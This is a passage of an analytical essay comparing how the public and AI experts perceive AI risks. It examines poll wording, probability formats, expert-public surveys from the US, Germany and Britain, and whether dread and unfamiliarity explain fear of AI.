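Roser restates Quinnipiac's result as 73% of Americans believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the poll measured concern, which is different from belief in a risk. Some of the 25% who were unconcerned may also think there is a small risk but not be bothered by it, in which case more than 73% believe there is one. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to express concern, because people only had to think that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, not that it probably would.

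Pollsters can get closer to people's priorities by making AI compete with other problems. They usually ask an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country today?", without listing answers. People will then name AI only if they think of it unprompted and consider it a bigger problem than prices, crime or whatever else is on their minds. On a concern scale, by contrast, people rate their feelings about a danger the pollster has just reminded them of.

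Choosing from a list of issues is a milder test, because the list reminds people of AI. Even so, in the poll that Jain described, only 6% of American voters put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of all the voters polled both did so and called human extinction from AI likely, so most of the 6% must have been thinking mainly of something else, perhaps jobs.

People who give AI a low priority may sincerely fear it. Someone may rank it third, behind housing and health care, and still worry about it every day. A voter may think AI threatens humanity but vote on another issue because they believe no politician can do anything about AI. An open question measures what people want dealt with first, which depends on how urgent and solvable a problem seems as well as how large it is.

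Questions about policy fall somewhere between the two. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The second question includes a downside, but it falls mostly on the companies. Respondents don't have to give up a tax cut or a new hospital to agree, so such high support for safety rules can coexist with very few people basing their vote on them.

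### Two percent or one in 30 million

When researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for a probability, the answers depended enormously on how people had to write the number, even though a probability should avoid the vagueness of words like "concerned" and "moderate".

The institute ran the experiment alongside its 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. It surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, as Williams explains in a post written with the institute. They estimated, in percentages, some of the same risks as the tournament's forecasters. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, noted that these figures lay between those of the superforecasters and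 the experts, who had put extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3% respectively. His first thought was that the institute could have avoided the trouble of a tournament by surveying random people online.

The researchers then asked the same people again in a different format. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. This time the median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

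The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 percent (1 in 50) to about 1 in 30 million. That lowers the expected deaths from 160 million, which would justify an enormous effort to prevent an AI catastrophe, to about 270, which is fewer than a large country's road deaths in a week.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters argued with each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. Members of the public changed their answers far more after seeing a list of unrelated events and a blank to fill in, without being given any new information about AI.

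The researchers introduced the examples and the odds together, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. To separate the effects, they would need four groups, so that percentages and odds were each tested with and without examples. The examples may have worked by suggesting what a sensible answer looks like. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people gave the lowest probability that was left. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be saying that the risk is as low as the form allows.

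The second possibility would mean that 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of belief than 2%. A person who thinks "possible, but very unlikely" has no number in mind and chooses one that seems to fit. That might be 1% or 2% when answering in percentages, or something near the bottom when choosing from a list of rare events. Hardly anyone would think of typing 0.0000033%, the percentage equivalent of 1 in 30 million.

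Research on how people read probabilities suggests that asking for odds could by itself also have lowered the answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20 people", and "1 in 20" less risky than "10 in 200", though all three are equal. A mildly worried person who would have written 1% may therefore find "1 in 100" alarmingly high and choose a smaller chance. This is only a plausible extension of the research, since the respondents in Karger's survey gave numbers rather than reading them.

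### What people mean by 5% and 50%

Karger gave an example of the problem from a *New York Times* podcast. The hosts asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested perhaps 15%. A forecaster who gave that number would be among the more alarmed participants in any expert survey, but in ordinary conversation 15% may mean only "not very likely".

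People get little practice with very small probabilities, because most of the percentages they hear, about rain, elections and discounts, fall between about 5% and 95%. Karger believes most people don't know how to think about chances of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and that examples would help. During the interview he asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000.

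Here the example raised the estimate and made it more accurate, so examples do not always push answers down. But the lightning example helps people estimate deaths from bee stings because both kill a few people every year, and nobody knows whether it helps them estimate the risk from AI. Researchers can at least test the method on events with known frequencies. Karger described one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events than others.

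Specialists also have trouble with very small probabilities. In past studies, experts, experienced forecasters and lay people all often gave some probability to nearly impossible events, according to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024). People forecasting the 2022 outbreak for that paper did so too, partly because the answer form did not let them give any range of outcomes a probability of zero.

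An answer of 50% can be even more misleading. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who write "50" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Suppose 70 of 100 people believe the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and the other 30 have no idea and write 50%. The average is 15.7%, although nobody in the group thinks the chance is close to that. The median is still 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians in surveys of the public. But if more than half of the group had no idea and wrote 50%, the median would be 50%.

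Asking people to choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank does not separate those who think the odds are even from those who have no opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk chose from a list of ranges, and the median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. Both groups would choose that range. Ranges can also hide small probabilities. If the lowest range on a list were 0–10% and analysts counted everyone in it as 5%, they would count a person who believed the chance was 1 in a million as 5%.

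### Comparing polls with expert probabilities

A comparison in level therefore needs the same answer format as well as the same event and deadline. Few polls meet these conditions.

| Type of answer | Example | Comparison with an expert probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac) | Not possible |
| Likelihood or risk in words | 17% "almost certain", 26% "moderate" (Politico) | Only if experts choose from the same words |
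| Priority among issues | 6% put AI in their top two (Jain) | Not possible |
| Percentage | 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (the institute's 2022 survey) | Possible, if experts also gave percentages |
| Odds beside familiar rare events | 1 in 30 million for the same event | Not until experts answer in the same form |

Answers given in words are hard to convert into probabilities. If the 17% who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll meant that AI has at least a 90% chance of destroying humanity, the average American's estimate would be at least 15%, even if everyone else put the chance at zero. But some of them may have meant that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, which they could believe while thinking it probably won't. A "moderate" risk has no agreed numerical meaning either.

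The 2% from the institute's survey is fairly comparable to the experts' 3%, since both groups judged the same event and answered in percentages. However, both figures may be far too high if answering in percentages inflates everyone's estimates of rare events. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. They would probably change their answers less than the public did, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many of the experts had settled views. But even a 100-fold drop would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

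Questions about moderately likely events avoid most of this problem, because people are used to percentages in the middle of the scale. The institute's 2026 question about a smaller AI accident is therefore a better basis for comparison than any question about extinction. Some of the public may still have answered 50% because they had no idea, which would have raised the public's median of 35% towards the experts' 62% and made the gap look smaller than it is.

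## Where do the public and experts differ when both are asked the same thing?

Three recent studies asked experts and the public the same questions about AI, and the results seem to conflict. In Germany, the public saw more risk than academic AI experts did. American adults worried more than experts about jobs, but not about false information. In the 2026 forecasting survey, experts thought a serious AI accident was much more likely than the public did.

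### How large each group thinks the risks are

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI experts. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from a list of 71 things AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

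The public rated the risk at 34.7 on average, and the experts rated it at 19.3. The public also saw less benefit (−5.2 versus 15.3) and was more negative overall (−19.7 versus −4.0). The gap in risk equals only about 0.4 points on the original six-point scale.

The ratings concern personal risk, so part of this gap may reflect different circumstances rather than different beliefs about AI. An AI researcher probably has less to fear from AI at work than the average German does. For the scenario that AI threatens "my professional future", the public's average risk rating was 15 and the experts' was −13. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of their analysis because they closely matched the answers about personal risk.

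The gap also differs greatly between kinds of scenario. The table groups the 71 scenarios by whether the public and the experts, on average, considered them good or bad overall. The averages are calculated from the ratings Brauner and colleagues list for each scenario.

| Scenarios | Number | Public's average risk rating | Experts' average risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups considered them bad | 37 | 46 | 40 |
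| Both groups considered them good | 15 | 12 | −11 |
| The groups disagreed | 19 | 31 | 5 |

The two groups nearly agree about the risk of outcomes that both dislike, such as surveillance or crime. The gap is about four times as large for scenarios that at least one group likes, such as AI that diagnoses illness or flies aircraft. The public rated the risk of AI creating many jobs at 29, while the experts rated it at −21. The average gap therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, and a list containing only crimes and disasters would have made the two groups look much more alike.

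The pattern is similar in the United States. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. In the table, "highly concerned" combines "extremely" and "very" concerned.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
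| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
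| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

The public and experts differ most on AI's overall effects and its benefits. They are almost equally concerned about inaccurate information, bias and weak regulation. An expert who expects AI to benefit the country may still worry about biased decisions, so experts' optimism does not mean they dismiss the dangers.

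The experts were much more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers' jobs, and public uncertainty can't fully explain the gap. Between 13% and 26% of the public said they were unsure, depending on the occupation. Even if 26% were unsure about truck drivers and all of them had instead predicted fewer jobs, the share of the public predicting fewer jobs would have reached only 59%. About three-quarters of each group expected cashiers' jobs to decline.

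The American and German studies appear to disagree about total employment. American experts were less likely than the public to predict fewer jobs, and a third of them expected little difference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*. In the German study, however, experts gave a slightly higher likelihood than the public did to AI destroying many jobs (57 against 46). This may be because experts also expect AI to create jobs. The German experts gave that scenario a likelihood of 16, while the public gave it −31. Someone who expects AI to both destroy and create many jobs can consistently predict that the total will barely change.

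Unlike those two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question asked for a probability, that of an AI accident causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answers were 35% for the public, 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. A constant chance of about 4% a year would produce the experts' figure, and slightly under 2% a year would produce the public's.

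The experts also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough 31% chance of the accident by 2035, so the experts thought it almost as likely within ten years as the public did within 25.

The superforecasters gave this smaller accident an even higher chance than the AI experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the experts did. This helps to rule out the explanation that the gap merely reflects the worries of people who spend their careers thinking about AI.

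### Why experts can see less risk and expect more accidents

The German experts' low risk ratings and the forecasting panel's high probabilities are compatible because they measure different things. A person may think an accident that kills 50 people somewhere in the world is very likely by 2050 and still feel that AI poses little danger to her personally. The German experts themselves gave low risk ratings on average but strongly expected some harms, rating the likelihood of criminals misusing AI at 91, compared with the public's 68.

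Experts generally expect AI to have larger effects, good and bad, than the public does. In the German study, experts' average likelihood rating across all 71 scenarios was 25, about twice the public's 13. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a similar difference in the forecasting panel's predictions of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin.

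Greater expectations of AI can't fully explain the higher accident forecasts, because the superforecasters gave the highest chance of an accident even though they thought the speed of AI progress would matter less for these diseases than the experts did. They and the experts may have considered more ways for an accident to happen than the public did. The forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and then transport accidents and deliberate attacks using AI. Someone who gives each of these five a 15% chance and treats them as independent will answer 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, while someone who thinks of only one will answer 15%. No one has tested whether this accounts for the gap, but an experiment could do so by showing some members of the public the list before they answer.

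### Which risks each group puts first

The German public matched the experts much more closely in how it ranked the 71 scenarios than in how high its ratings were. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.86 for how good or bad each scenario would be and 0.73 for how likely it was. Brauner and colleagues do not report a correlation for risk, but the one calculated from their ratings is 0.80.

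The public and the experts also agree fairly well about which bad outcomes are riskier. Among the 37 scenarios that both groups considered bad, the correlation for risk is 0.71. Looking at these scenarios separately matters because a list that mixes obviously good scenarios with obviously bad ones can easily produce a high correlation, since almost anyone will prefer better health to the end of humanity.

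| Rank | Public's highest risk ratings | Experts' highest risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals misuse AI (68) | Criminals misuse AI (78) |
| 2 | AI supervises our private life (67) | AI knows everything about me (74) |
| 3 | AI determines warfare (66) | AI determines warfare (72) |
| 4 | AI administers justice (65) | AI writes news independently (70) |
| 5 | AI makes political decisions (63) | AI controls which messages we receive (65) |

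Both groups ranked criminal misuse first and warfare third. The public was relatively more concerned about AI taking over decisions from judges and politicians, while experts were relatively more concerned about AI controlling information. The public ranked losing control of AI eighth, compared with 18th among experts.

The experts rated 17 of the 71 scenarios as riskier than the public did. The largest of these gaps was for AI that favours certain groups, which the experts rated at 62 and the public at 38. The experts also saw more risk in surveillance in public places and in news written by AI. But each expert saw only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one, and their ratings varied so much that chance alone could shift an average by up to about 25 points in either direction. The averages for single scenarios are therefore much less certain than the correlations.

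Some of the public's answers are also hard to take literally. Participants had to assume that a scenario came true before judging how good or bad it would be. On average, the public rated AI destroying humanity at −43 and criminals misusing AI at −66, which implies that criminal misuse would be worse than extinction. The experts rated them in the same order, at −81 and −92. Some people may have answered carelessly or been unable to take extinction seriously. Random answers would pull a group's averages towards 0, which may help explain why the public's ratings varied less between scenarios than the experts' did. They would not explain the public's higher average risk rating, which is further from 0 than the experts'.

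British data also show agreement about which harms matter. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers and compares some of their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Asked to choose from a list of possible harms, both groups picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

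The British public and the researchers differed much more about benefits. Among the public, 36% thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of the researchers did. Similarly, 28% of the public said the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers.

The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample was British, so differences in their answers could reflect nationality as well as expertise. O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere, which makes nationality a less likely explanation. The two groups were also surveyed at different times, which could still account for some of the gap.

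### How people weigh risks against benefits

Tracking in reasons is difficult to test, because most of these surveys asked for ratings and not explanations. Brauner and colleagues offer indirect evidence by examining how perceived risks and benefits predict a person's overall view of AI. They first averaged each participant's ratings over the scenarios that person saw, then fitted a linear equation for each group:

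- Public: overall value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: overall value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one sees ten points more risk, that person will typically rate AI 3.6 points lower overall. Between two experts, the difference is about 2 points. Benefits count about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for experts. The equation explains 82% of the variation in the public's overall ratings but only 55% in the experts', so experts' views depend more on things the researchers did not measure.

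The public views AI more negatively than experts do because it sees more risk and less benefit, not because it gives risk more weight. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual average of −19.7. The different weights barely change the average because the experts' equation starts from a lower constant.

The two groups also differ in how closely perceived risk and benefit are related. Members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. The experts seem better able to see AI as both useful and dangerous, though with only 119 of them, their correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to −0.45.

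A larger survey found a similar pattern. In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and two colleagues compared how 2,352 AI scientists and the public perceived AI's risks and benefits. Among the scientists, 41% were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, and 10% were sceptical. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and 25% were sceptical. If the sceptics saw high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, about half of each population saw high risks, but the scientists who did were much more likely to see high benefits as well.

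These differences concern how people vary within each group, and they nearly disappear when the analysis compares scenarios. When Brauner and colleagues repeated their calculations with each group's average rating of each scenario, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. Risk also had almost the same weight in both equations (−0.504 and −0.483), so both groups rate a scenario lower by about the same amount when it seems riskier. The claim that experts care less about risk therefore holds only when comparing individuals, much as dread explains differences between hazards better than differences between people.

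O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to asking for reasons by inviting researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3,718 answered. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the impact on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this result as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

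The answers don't fully support that reading because the question, like polls about the most important issue, measures priority, not how likely researchers think extinction is. The count also depends on how the answers were sorted. The team put alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, they make up at most 12% of answers, which is still a small minority but more than three times the headline figure. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask the public this question, so the results can't show whether the two groups worry for the same reasons.

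### Changes since 2024

Public concern about jobs has grown since the American comparison. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

The 2026 survey did not include experts, so it can't show whether the gap between them and the public has changed. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still used the 2024 survey to compare the two groups. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and experts may also have become more worried about jobs. The gap is unchanged if their figure has risen from 39% by seven points, as the public's has, but most of it has gone if their figure has reached 60%.

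### Who answered, and how

None of these studies had a random sample of AI experts, because no complete list of them exists. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, including people in their own academic networks, and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts in the final sample, 77 were from Germany and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. McClain and colleagues contacted authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and say their results represent only the experts who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and got a 7.6% response rate. The forecasting panel's public sample was also unusual, since it was mostly engaged participants from earlier studies, weighted to resemble the American population.

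The experts were also mostly men, which affects the comparison because women tend to be warier of AI. In the American survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among the public, the figures were 22% of men and 12% of women. The 27-point gap between male and female experts is larger than the 14-point gap between female experts and men in the public.

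The experts' overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 percentage points instead of 39. The mix of men and women therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The German study has the same imbalance, with men making up 78% of the experts but only 48% of the public. Its experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51.

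Experts' views also differ by where they work. Among the American experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A sample with more company employees would have shown more trust in companies.

Language may have added to the German gap, because the public answered in German and the experts in English. Even a careful translation can make a scenario sound more or less threatening. The American and forecasting studies did not have this problem and also found large gaps on some questions.

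The public also answers "don't know" more often than experts, which can create an apparent disagreement. In Britain, 37% of the public thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train their models on someone's text or images, compared with 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission. Leaving out people who gave no opinion does not remove the American gap on personal benefit. Among those who expected AI either to benefit or to harm them, 36% of the public and 84% of the experts expected a benefit.

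## Do dread and unfamiliarity explain fear of AI?

Studies comparing experts with the public show how far apart the two groups are, but rarely test why. One explanation, from psychometric studies of the 1970s and 1980s, is that people fear hazards that evoke dread and seem unfamiliar. AI seems to fit both descriptions because it is new, hardly anyone understands how it works, and the worst outcome people imagine is human extinction. But people could fear AI for other reasons, and few researchers have tested whether dread and unfamiliarity explain the fear.

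### AI on the original scales

Seven of the nine qualities in the table below come from the 1978 study. *Operational Research* (2023) lists the other two, fairness and observability, under dread and unfamiliarity.

Anyone who rates "AI" on these scales has to decide which kind they mean. The table compares a chatbot, a system that makes or guides decisions about people (such as bail, loan or medical treatment decisions), and a possible superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. The entries are arguments based on how these systems work or might work, not survey results.

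| Quality | Chatbot | Decision system | Possible superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Yes for users, no for people they deceive with it | Often not | No |
| Controllable by the person exposed | Largely | Hardly | No |
| Catastrophic | Rarely | Seldom in one event, but errors can repeat on a large scale | Yes |
| Fatal | Rarely | Sometimes, as in medicine or driving | Possibly for everyone |
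| Equitable | Mostly, since users also benefit | Often not | Harm shared by all, choice made by a few |
| New | Yes, but less so each year | Mixed, since computers have scored loans for decades | Yes |
| Observable | Partly, since users see the answers but may miss the errors | Often not, since people may not know a system judged them | Unknown, since it might conceal its aims |
| Delayed | Mixed | Mixed | Possibly sudden, after years without harm |
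| Understood by science | Partly | Varies from simple formulas to opaque networks | Poorly |

Chatbots, bail risk scores and superintelligence differ most clearly in how much control people have over them. A user can close a chatbot, but a defendant can't decline the risk score a judge reads before setting bail, and almost nobody would have a say in whether a company builds a superintelligence.

Some of the old scales fit AI badly. On the catastrophe scale, people rate whether a risk kills one person at a time or many at once. Software that misreads a certain kind of scan harms patients one at a time, but if 500 hospitals use it, they will all make the same mistake. The fairness scale is also hard to apply, because extinction would harm everyone equally, yet a few companies would have taken the risk on everyone's behalf in the hope of profit.

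On Slovic's 1987 map of hazards, a chatbot would probably fall near microwave ovens, which people found unfamiliar but not very frightening. A superintelligence would fall near reactor accidents and radioactive waste, which scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Decision systems would fall at various points in between, depending on the decision. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) call AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". This description fits a superintelligence much better than a chatbot, and they did not measure either quality.

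A few entries in the table have some indirect support. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked people about the social risk and social value of AI applications that most of a group of Italian students had heard of and recognised as AI. To the researchers' surprise, people saw medical uses such as assisted surgery as the riskiest. These were among the better-known applications, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, and the risk of dying during surgery is a more obvious one.

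Researchers have also measured perceived control over AI. *Suspicious of AI?* describes a survey that asked people whether AI made important areas of their lives uncontrollable and whether it made them feel powerless. However, the theory is about differences between hazards, and these questions cover only AI. An average of 4 out of 7 would not show whether AI seems less controllable than a nuclear plant.

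### The missing comparison with nuclear power

One study did rate AI on the same scales as nuclear energy. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, from −100 to 100. In another, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on nine seven-point scales that closely follow those of 1978. Each item therefore received an average of about 150 risk ratings and about 47 ratings on each of the nine scales.

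The nine qualities predicted 82% of the variation in average risk ratings, even for items the researchers had set aside while fitting their equation. The old scales therefore still work well for hazards in general. The article does not report AI's scores, but Hussain and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could test whether AI is a special case.

Researchers could fit the equation to the other 1,003 items, use it to predict AI's riskiness from its nine qualities, and compare the prediction with the rating people gave. Such predictions are typically off by about 0.43 standard deviations, the square root of 1 − 0.818. If people rated AI a full standard deviation riskier than predicted, something the nine scales miss would probably be adding to their fear. If the prediction came close, the rating would need no special explanation.

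Even then, the answer would only describe how people saw AI in October 2022. Data collection ended seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had never talked to a capable chatbot. Participants also rated the term "artificial intelligence" without any further description, so some may have pictured a film robot and others a route planner.

Researchers who have since applied the psychometric method to AI have often replaced its scales. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, for example, examines whether people see a task as subjective or objective and how risky they think errors would be. These measures help compare one AI task with another, but not AI with gene technology.

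A current comparison would need about a dozen hazards, including chatbots, AI that advises judges, autonomous weapons, superintelligence, nuclear power, GM food, X-rays and radon. One group would rate each hazard's risk and another would rate its qualities, such as dread, so that nobody could adjust a dread rating to match the risk rating they had just given. AI experts and radiation experts would do the same tasks. Repeating the study every year would show whether chatbots move closer to bicycles and power mowers on the map as they become ordinary, and whether people fear them less as this happens.

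### Does familiarity reduce alarm?

If unfamiliarity drives alarm, people who use or understand AI should worry less about it. Several studies find this, but the effect is small. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) looks only at the 1,100 Germans from the team's comparison with experts. Those who scored higher on "AI readiness", which combines understanding of AI with confidence in using it, saw less risk in the 71 scenarios. The correlation was −0.175, so readiness accounts for about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Krieger and others, which found that familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks.

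Familiarity seems to be more closely related to perceived benefits than to perceived risks. Among the Germans, readiness correlated more strongly with perceived benefit (0.274) than with risk. Gabbiadini and colleagues found the same pattern in a preliminary study of 291 people, mostly young and European. People who said they knew more about AI thought it more valuable to society, with a correlation of 0.234, but the correlation with risk was only −0.109, too weak to rule out chance. People who know AI well may have found more uses for it without becoming much less worried.

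Another survey found no relationship between people's self-rated knowledge of AI and their concern about it. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 American adults how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that self-rated knowledge had a correlation of −0.06 with overall concern. A curve in which concern rises or falls only at high levels of knowledge fitted no better. However, only ten participants called themselves experts, so the survey could not detect a change in concern at that level.

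Self-rated knowledge may also be a poor guide to what people know. In Fernbach's research on GM food, the strongest opponents rated their understanding highest but scored lowest on a science test. If AI is similar, a survey that relies on self-ratings could miss an effect of knowledge or even make it appear reversed.

The kind of knowledge probably matters as well. In Field's survey, AI experts who knew ideas from safety research tended to be more worried, though their worry may have led them to the research. People who use a chatbot to write emails learn mainly that it is useful and sometimes wrong, which gives them good reason to relax. Reading about AI models deceiving their testers also makes people more familiar with AI, but it gives them little reassurance because it describes a danger that daily use would rarely reveal.

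The Clearer Thinking survey included a small experiment in which 203 randomly chosen participants saw a longer description of each danger, with examples, while the other 200 saw only a one-sentence definition. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail makes no meaningful difference. That is a little too strong, because a result that just misses significance at 0.14 is also compatible with a true effect of about 0.28. The experiment also tested the effect of reading about dangers, which differs from the familiarity people gain by using a product safely for a year.

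Trends over time seem to contradict the theory more directly. Use of AI has grown enormously since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Yet *AI Alarm Bells* (Wyld, 2025), which uses data from the Munich Security Index, reports that perceived risk from AI rose steadily in the G7 countries between 2022 and 2025. In the United States, young adults tend to use AI more than older adults do, but the share of young adults who expected it to reduce jobs was higher in 2026 than in 2024.

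Familiarity with AI could calm people even as public alarm rises, because AI itself has changed. Suppose users rate their worry at 4 out of 10 and non-users at 6. If the share of users grows from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, average worry falls from 5.6 to 4.8. But if AI also becomes more capable and everyone's worry rises by one point, the average rises to 5.8, even though each new user is less worried than they would have been without using AI.

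This example also shows why the German correlation is hard to interpret. Users may be calmer because using AI reassured them, or because nervous people avoid it. None of these studies assigned people to use AI. Researchers could test this by offering free access to a random half of a group of non-users and measuring everyone's worry several months later, before and after asking about particular dangers. The evidence so far suggests that unfamiliarity explains at most a small part of why some people are more alarmed than others.

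### Which AI dangers people fear most

Participants in the Clearer Thinking survey were most concerned about AI misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. Dread should have a more visible effect on which dangers people fear most, but the most dreadful possibilities ranked lower. Autonomous weapons came sixth and superintelligence 13th, although participants who saw the full description of superintelligence read that it could end all life on earth. The middle of the ranking is uncertain, but participants were clearly more concerned about the top three than about weapons or superintelligence.

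A 2025 University of Zurich study also found more alarm about present harms, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Even so, a person may dread superintelligence more than anything else on the list but think it is far away or impossible, and a question about concern combines that dread with the person's sense of how likely or near the outcome is. Dread may therefore predict how bad people think an outcome would be without predicting how much they worry about it this year.

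The German scenarios fit the theory better. The public rated crime, surveillance and warfare as the riskiest. They rated AI being humorous (−22.5 on a scale from −100 to 100), creating valuable art (−11.2) and serving as a conversation partner in elderly care (−5.9) as the safest. Newness alone doesn't seem to frighten people much, since joking machines are about as new as anything on the list and crime, surveillance and war are much older. But Brauner and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate dread or newness, so classifying the scenarios by these qualities is an interpretation made after seeing the results.

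When people rated 71 AI scenarios, how likely they thought a scenario was had little to do with how risky they considered it. The correlation was 0.15, and with so few scenarios the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.37. People thought self-driving cars were the most likely development but did not place them among the greatest risks. Slovic and his colleagues found something similar for nuclear power, which people rated as very risky while expecting few deaths in an average year. In both cases, people seem to have judged risk mainly by how bad the outcome would be if it happened.

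### One general worry about AI

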